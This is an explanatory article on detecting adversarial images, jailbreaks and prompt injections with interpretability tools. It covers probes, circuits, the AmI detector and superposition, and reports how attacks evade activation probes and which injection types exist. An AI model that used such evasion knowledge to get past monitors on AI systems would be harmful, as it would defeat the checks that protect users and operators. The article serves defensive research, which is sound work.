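# Detecting adversarial inputs with interpretability when the attacker's features are unknown

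## The question and the concepts behind it

An adversarial input is one that someone has built or altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. Most defences examine the input or the model's answer. Defenders can also use interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, to examine the numbers the model computes between input and answer. But many interpretability tools need someone to specify beforehand which internal properties matter, and a defender rarely knows which ones an attack will use.

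In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered a photograph of a panda by shifting its colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by at most 16 levels each. A person still sees a panda, but versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a dog. Other altered images led models to describe a pizza as elephants and a butterfly as a train. With 121 trial queries per image to the model under attack, the method succeeded on 97% of images against GPT-5, 85% against Gemini and 70% against Claude. Without any trial queries, it still succeeded on 93%, 81% and 64%, respectively. The attackers had no access to the internals of any of the three models.

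The company that runs the model does have that access. Suppose its engineers can tell from the network's inner layers that it is representing a dog. An alarm for dogs would flag every honest photograph of a dog, and it would miss an attacker who used elephants instead. The question is what the engineers should look for when they don't know which features an attacker will use.

### Adversarial inputs, jailbreaks and backdoors

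The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a vocabulary for attacks on AI. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example as a modified sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave at deployment time, that is, after training is over. The attacker leaves the model alone and changes only what goes into it. For image classifiers there is a standard formal version, which Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, state as follows. Take a classifier g and an image x that it labels correctly. An adversarial example is an image x′ with

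g(x′) ≠ g(x) and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where Δ measures how far apart the two images are and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, the first condition becomes g(x′) = t. In the panda case Δ is the largest change to any single colour value, ε is 16, and a description of a dog takes the place of t.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. It fits the broad definition of an adversarial input because the output is forbidden, but no ε limits how much the attacker can change the input. The attacker may translate the request into Zulu, split it into harmless-looking pieces or append a string of odd characters. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) points out that many jailbreaks keep the harmful intent while changing the wording and structure. A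 defender can therefore look for a harmful request, a property that can be named before any attack arrives, whereas the altered panda has no comparable property.

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and later sets off with a trigger in the input. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a small square of white pixels that makes the model output whatever label the attacker chose. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) note in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* that training a model on adversarial examples, called adversarial training, works against such examples at deployment but may not work against backdoors.

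Detection results for backdoors do not necessarily carry over to adversarially perturbed images either. Poisoned training teaches the network a response to the trigger, so the model contains something specific to the attack for a detector to find. An attacker who perturbs an image of a panda has to exploit what the network learned from ordinary data. Backdoors are also convenient for experimenters, who choose the trigger themselves and can produce as many triggered inputs as they like. Catching every triggered input is therefore a different task from detecting a perturbed panda, and possibly an easier one.

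### Activations, features and circuits

While a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. One might hope to read them one at a time, but according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, a single neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Researchers therefore tend to work with directions in the space of activations. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and the usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction. The activations h at some layer are then roughly a weighted sum:

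h ≈ Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ is the feature's strength in this input. Projecting h onto vⱼ gives an estimate of aⱼ. In a toy network with two activations, "fur" might be the direction (1, 0) and "grass" the direction (0, 1). Activations of (3, 1) then mean fur at strength 3 and grass at strength 1, and adding (2, 0) would make the network treat the image as furrier. Real layers have thousands of activations. According to a widely held hypothesis called superposition, they represent even more features than activations, so the feature directions overlap and the projections are only approximate.

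The formula is a working assumption. Simple linear classifiers can recover many concepts from activations, and adding a direction to the activations often changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. But researchers have also found representations that are not straight lines, and Barez and colleagues conclude that the linear picture is a useful approximation in some settings. They add two cautions that matter to a defender. Finding a direction that controls refusal, for example, does not show that this direction is all there is to refusal inside the model. A concept that a network uses also need not have a human name, although most interpretability research has studied concepts that people readily understand.

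A hypothesised feature is one that an analyst names before looking for it in the model. It may be the shape of a nose in a face image or harmful intent in a prompt. The analyst collects inputs with and without the feature, finds the direction or neurons that track it, and can then monitor them on new inputs.

A circuit is a part of the network's computation that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. Formally, it is a subgraph whose nodes are features or network components and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Barez and colleagues describe two ways of finding one. In capability circuit discovery, the researcher defines a behaviour by a dataset of queries that exercise it, then looks for a minimal set of components that reproduces the model's performance on that dataset. In query-level discovery, the researcher traces how features interact to produce the model's answer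 to a single query.

### The objection of 2023

In July 2023, Pai, Carranza and colleagues at Stanford University argued in *FACADE*, a short workshop paper, that circuit analysis as then practised was poorly suited to defence. Researchers had overwhelmingly studied circuits for features specified in advance, such as curves, colours or orientations in images. To use the same method against an attack, a defender would have to be able to specify its features beforehand, which they wrote is "rarely the case" in real deployments. They also held that such circuit work extrapolates poorly between models with different mechanisms. They proposed searching instead for statistically unusual circuits, which requires no named features, but reported no experiments.

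The complaint about method still largely holds. Capability circuit discovery still begins with a dataset that exercises the behaviour, and nobody can write that dataset for an attack they haven't seen. Query-level discovery doesn't need such a dataset, since it starts from a single input and can use automatically extracted features. But someone must still decide which of a day's million inputs to trace and recognise an attack in the result, and these two tasks are most of the detection problem.

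The objection applies only to detectors that depend on a named feature. A defender with a hundred attacked images could look for a direction that separates them from clean ones without knowing what the direction means. A defender with only clean images could learn what normal processing looks like and flag departures from it. Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022) had raised much the same concern a year earlier in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, though they were not studying circuits. They argued that the defender usually does not know the attack in advance, and that detectors trained on particular attacks do poorly on others, so they trained theirs on clean images alone. The dispute is therefore about how much a detector can do without knowledge of the attack, which has to be settled by measurement.

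### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each input a score and flag the inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, recall is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and that a detector flags 90 of the attacks and 495 of the 9,900 clean inputs. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%, but its precision is only 90 out of 585, or about 15%. On a test set with 100 attacked and 100 clean inputs, the same detector would have a precision of about 95%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in a service where nearly all users are honest.

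AUROC summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attacked input scores above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss attacks at a low false-positive rate. If every attacked input scored above 90% of the clean inputs and below the remaining 10%, the AUROC would be 0.90, yet the detector would catch nothing at a false-positive rate of 5%. Tehabsim and colleagues found milder cases of this when they tested four detectors that read model internals against twelve families of jailbreaks. Some detectors had a high AUROC but low recall on the same family at a strict threshold. The researchers recommend reporting recall separately for each family at a stated low false-positive rate, with 1% as their stricter setting.

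A defender normally sets the detector's threshold on a sample of clean inputs so that only a small share of them, such as 5%, score above it. That rate holds only while later clean inputs resemble the sample. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% rate on 200 curated instructions and then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. Its false-positive rate, with no attacker involved, was 12% on one language model and between 24% and 27% on three others.

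### Known attacks, unseen attacks and no attack data

"Unknown" can mean several things, and experiments test different ones. The defender may have examples of the attack itself (a known attack), examples of other attacks only (an unseen attack), or only clean inputs (no attack data). The defender does not need to name a feature in any of these cases, but the amount of information to learn from differs greatly between them.

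A detector that works well on a known attack can fail on an unseen one. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests detectors of altered images on an open vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL. One detector averages the activations of clean images and those of attacked images, then classifies a new image by its similarity to the two averages. With examples of a recent attack called M-Attack, it caught 87 of 100 images altered by M-Attack. With examples of only an older attack, SSA-CWA, it caught 4. A second detector, which counts active features that earlier attacks had also activated, fell from 95 to 35. Both detectors used thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 2%. When they combined signals from three layers, they caught 100 and 99 of the M-Attack images without any examples of that attack. The drop is therefore avoidable, at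 least between these two attacks, but it could not have been predicted from the 87% detection rate alone.

Prompts show a similar gap. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 in all, and trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUROC on the language model Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912, and across four models the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. This is partly because many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could score well by recognising where a prompt came from, for example by the formatting of an email. A held-out dataset does not always contain a new kind of attack, which if anything makes the result more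 worrying, because a change of source was enough to lower the score.

Adding attack examples can have a downside. Tehabsim and colleagues changed the reference prompts their detectors relied on and found that better coverage of one jailbreak family could come with worse coverage of others.

A detector's success with examples of other attacks is weak evidence that a defender with no attack examples can succeed. In the Qwen2.5-VL study, the second detector took its features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few learned features. It worked because the experimenters used attacked images to choose which features to count. They also tried the simplest score that needs no attack examples, the same autoencoder's error in rebuilding the activations, and found a negligible difference between clean and attacked images. This was one score in one study, and other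 scores built from clean data may do better.

Detectors that don't use interpretability had already made some progress on this problem. Xu and colleagues compared a model's prediction on an image with its prediction on a simplified copy, which had fewer colours or was smoothed, and flagged large disagreements. "Feature" in their title means a property of the input, such as colour depth. At a false-positive rate of around 5%, they caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits and 85% on two sets of colour images, all from attackers who did not know about the defence. Cheng and colleagues trained a detector only on clean images and reached AUROCs between 0.897 and 0.949 on three sets of small images.

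## Detectors built on features chosen in advance

Pai and colleagues objected to circuit discovery, so the strength of their objection depends on where that method requires a person to guess. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared several circuit studies and found the same three steps in them. First, researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset that brings it out and a measure of success. Second, they decide which parts of the network to treat as units. Third, they disable units and connections in turn and discard those the behaviour does not need.

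### Finding a circuit step by step

A much-cited example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers wrote 15 such sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers' main measure of success was the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

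They used the model's 144 attention heads as units. These heads copy information from some positions in the text to others. They left out the MLPs, the layers between the heads, although the model could no longer do the task with every MLP after the first disabled. A circuit built this way cannot contain an MLP, so an attack that acted through one would lie outside it.

The last step rests on activation patching. Let x be an original sentence and x′ a corrupted version of it. The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activations, then runs it on x again while overwriting the activation a of one unit with its value from x′. If m is the measure of success, the unit's effect is

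m(x) − m(x, with a(x′) in place of a(x)).

A large effect means the behaviour depends on the unit. But patching removes only the information that differs between x and x′. If the corrupted sentences had different names but still repeated one of them, a head that detects repetition would produce much the same output on the original and corrupted sentences, and would look unimportant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues therefore used corrupted sentences with three unrelated names and no repetition. To choose these sentences, they already needed an idea of what the behaviour depends on.

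The circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. They also disabled the copying heads and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads did the copying instead. A component can therefore have little effect on ordinary inputs and still matter on unusual ones.

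Conmy and colleagues automated the last step. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and patches one connection at a time. If this changes the circuit's output by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. Researchers still choose the behaviour, dataset, corrupted inputs and threshold, and these choices can affect the result. On two tiny models whose algorithms the researchers knew, ACDC did poorly with corrupted inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros.

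Activation patching is slow because each measurement requires another run of the model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses a faster approximation, attribution patching, which estimates the change in m from its slope:

change in m ≈ (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂m/∂a

If patching would lower a head's output by 2, and m rises by 0.5 for each unit of that output, the estimated change in m is −1. Estimating the change for every unit takes one run on each sentence and one backward pass, which computes all the slopes together. The approximation assumes that m changes linearly, so it can misjudge a unit whose effect levels off. The search takes less compute this way, but it still needs a behaviour to search for. Some later detectors use attribution scores as signs that an input is unusual, without naming a behaviour.

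Wang, Variengien and colleagues also used their circuit to design an attack. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" so that both names were repeated. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers note that someone could have found this attack without the circuit, and they could not fully explain why it worked. The heads that normally attend to the second "John" now attended to the second "Mary" as well. This pattern occurred in neither their original nor their corrupted sentences, so even this mild attack had moved the model outside the data on which they had based their explanation.

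### Published circuits on their worst inputs

An 87% match is an average, and an attacker looks for the exceptions. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the inputs on which three published circuits depart furthest from the full model. Besides the indirect-object circuit and the one for the "greater than" task with years, they tested a circuit that predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function, which comes from a small four-layer model. For each input they compared the model's probabilities for the next word, M, with the circuit's, C, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

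D = Σ M(w) log(M(w)/C(w)), summed over all words w.

The divergence is zero when the circuit and the model agree. If the model is certain of a name, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that name a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means a probability of about 1 in 7,000.

The researchers computed the circuit's output by replacing the activations on every connection outside it with those from a corrupted input. In one test they paired inputs as the original studies had done. For example, both sentences about Mary and John mentioned the same place and object. In a harsher test they allowed any corrupted input from the task. Each test covered a million pairs.

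| Task | Original pairing: mean | Original pairing: worst | Any pairing: mean | Any pairing: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python parameter | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The harsher test arguably scrambles more than the circuits' discoverers intended, but Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published explanation of the indirect-object circuit gives no role to the place or the object, so changing them should not matter. That circuit also fails badly in its worst cases under the original pairing. In one, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. The "greater than" circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases under the harsher test, its top prediction matched the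 model's.

No attacker wrote the sentences on which the indirect-object circuit and the full model disagreed most. Many of them involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A defender who flagged every disagreement between the circuit and the model would therefore flag these harmless sentences. Monitoring only the circuit's attention heads would miss activity elsewhere in the model.

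Inputs from outside the dataset are a harder problem. The researchers prove how many samples are needed to bound the typical divergence. With 1,282 random inputs, the value at the 96th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of lying above the true 95th percentile. But this guarantee covers only inputs drawn at random from the same source, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. The indirect-object dataset contains just eight objects. The researchers expect larger gaps on anything else, such as a sentence in which Mary plans to give someone an atomic bomb, but they did not test this.

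Circuit discovery can thus help with a known attack, since a set of attacked inputs can serve as the dataset. Pai and colleagues' objection still applies when the attack is unseen or there is no attack data. None of these studies tested a circuit as a detector, so even its usefulness against known attacks is inferred from the method. Newer circuits made of learned features at least avoid some of the choices about units.

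### Naming what a normal decision should use

A defender can also specify the features of normal inputs without specifying the attacker's. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) did this in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* for VGG-Face, a network that recognises people from photographs. A person recognises an actress by her eyes, nose and mouth, and an attack that changes a few pixel values leaves these intact. The researchers reasoned that if the network then identifies her as somebody else, its decision cannot be based on features that humans perceive.

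To build the detector AmI, researchers first had to identify which neurons respond to each part of the face. Annotators marked the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth on a few images. To find the neurons for the nose, the researchers pasted other people's noses into a photograph and noted which neurons changed by more than the median for their layer. They then pasted the original nose into other people's faces and noted which neurons changed by no more than the median. They called the neurons that passed both tests "witnesses" for the nose. Using ten training images, they found fewer than 20 witnesses for each part of the face in each layer, out of 64 to 4,096 neurons.

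They then made a second version of the network that amplifies the witnesses and dampens other strongly active neurons. A witness with activation v gets the new value

v′ = εv + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ)))v,

where min and σ are the smallest value and the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in that layer. The setting ε = 1.15 gives every witness a small boost, and β, set to 60, controls an additional boost for the stronger ones. A smaller β means more amplification. AmI flags an image if the two versions of the network identify different people.

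Across seven kinds of attack, AmI detected 94% of altered images and wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean ones. Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing, which compares predictions on an image and a simplified copy, detected 55% and wrongly flagged 23.32% on the same task. Tao and colleagues chose ε and β using 100 clean images, so in principle AmI needs no attack data.

The researchers also tested how much the named features contributed. Amplifying the witnesses without dampening the rest caught only 8% to 19% of attacks that add a patch to the image. Dampening alone caught 94% to 97%, with a false-positive rate of 7.87%. When the researchers left out one attribute, detection mostly fell by less than 5 points, but the false-positive rate rose to between 18% and 27%. An incomplete list of features mainly produced false alarms, because it no longer covered some of the legitimate reasons for a decision.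 Four attributes may be nearly enough for faces, but it is hard to see how anyone would write such a list for everything that people legitimately ask a chatbot.

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found AmI ineffective as a defence. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, later reran the original code on six of the attack settings. With β at its default of 60, AmI detected between 19% and 66% of altered images, whereas the original paper reported 85% to 98%. Ma and Ye could match the published figures exactly, but only by choosing β separately for each attack, with values from 8 to 19, which someone who doesn't know the attack cannot do.

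Lowering β also seems to make AmI less selective. When Ma and Ye set it to 5 in another test, AmI flagged all 1,320 altered images that had fooled the network, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 (92%) that the network still recognised correctly. The correctly recognised images were not clean, since an attack had changed them too, but such a high rate suggests that the detector was reacting to nearly everything. The detection rate also varied with the operating system and the software framework.

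### Probes trained on labelled attacks

With a probe, nobody has to say which neurons or directions matter. The defender labels examples as attacks or harmless inputs, and training finds a direction w and a constant b such that

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

is high for attacks and low for harmless inputs, where h stands for the activations. The human hypothesis is now in the labels and the choice of examples. For a known attack this often works very well. For an unseen one, everything depends on whether w captures something that the new attack shares with the old ones.

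In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, which combined 300 harmful requests with 35 attack methods. They trained probes on five open language models to predict from the prompt's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed. When the training data covered all methods, accuracy exceeded 80% on three models and reached at least 70% on the other two. They then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the remaining one. Accuracy was often worse than guessing and averaged below 70% on most models. The probes transferred better on one model, a Mistral model without specific safety training. More flexible, non-linear probes had similar problems.

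When the researchers shifted a model's activations in the direction that a non-linear probe associated with successful jailbreaks, the model complied with more harmful requests, so the probe had found something that affects the model's behavior. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features, but allow that a universal feature may exist that their probes could not capture. The result is less discouraging for defenders than it looks, because every prompt in the dataset contained a harmful request and the probes had to tell successful attempts from failed ones, while a detector only has to detect the attempt.

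A probe that detects malicious requests in one dataset can miss them in another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious requests from harmless ones, using one dataset of each. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-back examples from the same datasets. On two other collections of malicious requests, they caught between 0% and 43%, although these were plain requests without any jailbreak. A classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, which suggested that the probes relied on wording.

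To check, the researchers replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless questions as malicious, but classified most of them correctly once the researchers paraphrased them. Using a single source of malicious requests for training makes this an unusually narrow test, and Fomin's probes, which were trained on many datasets, lost far less performance when tested on a new one. But both results occur because probes learn whatever separates the two sets of training examples, whether or not that is the property the labels describe.

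*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows how much probes can gain from better training examples. It studies indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Researchers had reported an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 for probes that detect such instructions. Kale and Vishwanath reached 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test without looking at the model, using seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the length of the texts. They then added two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting.

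In the training applications, this cut the median false-alarm rate across six open models at the default threshold from 59% to 17% on the injection-free moments and from 95% to 11% on the harmless notices. The type of classifier was the same before and after. False alarms were even lower in new applications. At a threshold that flagged 1% of normal content in the training applications, the probe caught 82% of the injections that had fooled the agent, up from 69%. But results in new applications varied between models, and at the default threshold the probe caught only 58% of injections written as plain text, down from 89%.

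Detectors sometimes transfer to new attacks without such measures. *BASIS* (2026) trained an injection probe on one of six attack types at a time and tested it on the others. On Qwen3-8B, every probe scored all attacks higher than the harmless inputs. However, the six types, which include "ignore injection", "fake completion" and "combined injection", are closely related, and all of them insert an instruction into a text. Kirch and colleagues held out methods as different as role-play and unusual spelling. The detector in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) had an even easier test, since its 200 test prompts came from the same collection as the jailbreaks in its training data. The paper proposes to cover further attack families by adding examples of them, which requires knowing those attacks in advance.

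### Is harmful intent a broad enough hypothesis?

Even if nobody can name an attack's features in advance, a defender could look for its purpose. Defenders can train a probe for harmful intent on harmful and harmless requests, without any jailbreaks. If the probe still responds after an attacker has disguised the request, it works against jailbreaks that nobody has seen. This is the best answer to Pai and colleagues that still uses the approach they criticised.

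Language models do contain the necessary information. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked the models whether a request was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, including on the collections where the probes had failed. Companies also find such probes useful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect one broad concept, requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as separate language models used as classifiers and cost far less to run. Jailbreaks remained difficult to detect, and every method tested missed more than 1% of them.

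Disguising a harmful request can also remove the signal entirely. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on a middle layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but it blocked none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. An adaptive attack is a harder test than a new jailbreak, but the result shows that a harmful request can be worded so that the probe doesn't detect it. The same probe also separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.792, so part of what it measured was unrelated to harm.

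Broad hypotheses produce false alarms too. Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs injection probes on what its agents read in many of its products. In such layered systems, flagged text goes to a slower, more thorough check, so a false alarm uses some extra computation but does not block an honest user.

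Looking for harmful intent is therefore a useful first filter for jailbreaks, though it will miss some new attacks while catching many. It is less suited to prompt injection, where an ordinary instruction from the user, such as "send money to this account", becomes an attack if it comes from a stranger's email. There the defender would have to look for instructions that depart from the user's request. The defender can still name that feature in advance, which isn't possible with the altered panda.

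## How an attack can work without a feature of its own

An attack may have no features of its own for a defender to name in advance or even recognise afterwards. In a network with superposition, an attacker can make small changes to many ordinary features, none of which is a sign of an attack, and together these changes can activate a feature that the input doesn't contain. Researchers have demonstrated this in small networks and found signs of it in image classifiers, but they disagree about how many real attacks work this way.

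### Superposition and interference

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that layers normally represent more features than they have activations. The image classifier ResNet-18 scores 1,000 classes from 512 activations, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens (words or parts of words) from 4,096. Each activation is one dimension, and a 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so some of the 1,000 class directions must overlap.

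To see what overlap does, assume that the activations are exactly the weighted sum h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ and that every direction has length 1. Projecting h onto vⱼ, which is how one reads feature j, then gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the feature's true strength, since vⱼ·vⱼ = 1. The second term is interference, the false reading that other active features cause. Each of those features adds its strength times vⱼ·vᵢ, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

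In the toy network with two activations, "fur" was the direction (1, 0) and "grass" was (0, 1). A third feature, "snow", has to overlap with at least one of them. If its direction is (0.6, 0.8), an image that contains only snow, at strength 1, produces a fur reading of 0.6.

This works in real networks because most features are absent from most inputs, and because overlaps in large layers can be small. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. With only a few features active, interference stays low, and the network can learn to ignore readings below a threshold. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that this protection works only while the total interference stays small. An attacker can choose which features to activate so that their contributions all have the same sign and add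 up.

### A worked example

Suppose that "dog" fires when its reading exceeds 0.3, and that an attacker may change each feature of the input by at most 0.2. All the features start at zero. Raising "dog" itself gives a reading of 0.2, so the attack fails. But suppose that 20 unrelated features, such as stripes, bricks and water, each have a cosine of 0.1 with "dog". Raising each of them by 0.2 gives a reading of

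20 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4,

and "dog" fires, although its true strength is still zero.

An alarm on any one of the 20 features, also with a threshold of 0.3, would not have gone off, because that feature rose only to 0.2 (ignoring interference among the 20). An alarm on "dog" would have gone off, but it would also go off for an ordinary photograph with a dog at strength 0.4, so no single feature's reading distinguishes the attack from that photograph.

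The attack makes many small changes, so a count of active features can reveal it if the count includes weak ones. With a cut-off of 0.3, the attack adds one active feature, "dog" itself. With a cut-off of 0.1, it adds 21, which would stand out if ordinary images had about five. The activations as a whole also move further: if the 20 directions are at right angles to one another, the activations move by 0.2 × √20 ≈ 0.89, more than four times as far as when the attacker raises "dog" alone.

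The attacker's advantage here depends on the limit applying to each feature separately. If it applied instead to the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squares), the best mixture of "dog" and the 20 other features would give a reading of only 0.22, and the attacker would need more than 125 overlapping features to exceed 0.3. Attackers of real networks also change pixels rather than features, so they have to find pixel changes that have the right effect.

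*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which first linked superposition to adversarial examples, tested the idea in small networks whose features the researchers knew. With the attacker's change limited to a tenth of the average input size, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. The paper also warned against detecting bad behaviour by measuring the cosine similarity between a new input's activations and those of known bad examples. Under superposition, the directions of unrelated features can have a positive cosine similarity, so a positive result may not show that the inputs share a feature.

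### Predicting the best attack

If interference is what attackers exploit, the overlaps between directions should predict what a successful attack looks like. Stevinson and colleagues worked this out for a simple network. A matrix W turns the input x into activations h = Wx, and the network scores each class c by reading along a direction w_c, so that the score is w_c·h. To move an input from its true class s to a target class t, the attacker has to raise the difference between the two scores, (w_t − w_s)·h. A change δ to the input raises it by

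(w_t − w_s)·Wδ = δ·Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

For a change of a given length, the dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the best attack is proportional to Wᵀ(w_t − w_s). This attack changes each input number in proportion to the overlap between that number's direction and w_t − w_s, even if the number has nothing to do with either class.

The best attack can make its biggest change to the input for a class that is neither the source nor the target. Consider an example with three classes in two dimensions. Each class has one input number, which the network writes and reads along the same direction: (1, 0) for class 1, (0, 1) for class 2 and (0.71, −0.71) for class 3. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, class 2's direction minus class 1's is (−1, 1), and the three input numbers change in the ratio −1 : 1 : −1.41, so class 3's changes the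 most. If class 3 had the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, the best attack would not change its input number.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The formula describes the best attack on any such linear network, with or without superposition. The case for superposition therefore depends on the experiments.

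Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a task in which each class receives some numbers as evidence and the class with the largest total is correct. This let them recompute the correct answer after each attack, and they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. PGD does not use their formula, but the cosine similarity between the attacks it found and those the formula predicted was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for random directions.

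When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions were at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This control changes the size of the layer as well as the overlaps, so the researchers also kept the layer at two dimensions and added classes. Accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. Together, the two controls are good evidence that superposition creates the vulnerability in these networks, although adding classes also makes the task harder.

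The same geometry can explain why attacks on one network often work on another. The best attack depends only on the overlaps between directions, and rotating all the directions together doesn't change these, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. When the input numbers were independent, each network arranged its classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when classes occurred in pairs, and to 98% with a pattern of co-occurrence that forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

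### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also ran tests on real images, using vision transformers, a common type of image network, trained with a narrow layer before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared how strongly the pixel change pushed towards each class with how much that class's direction overlapped with w_t − w_s. They left out the source and target classes, for which the two would agree anyway. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100. One attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

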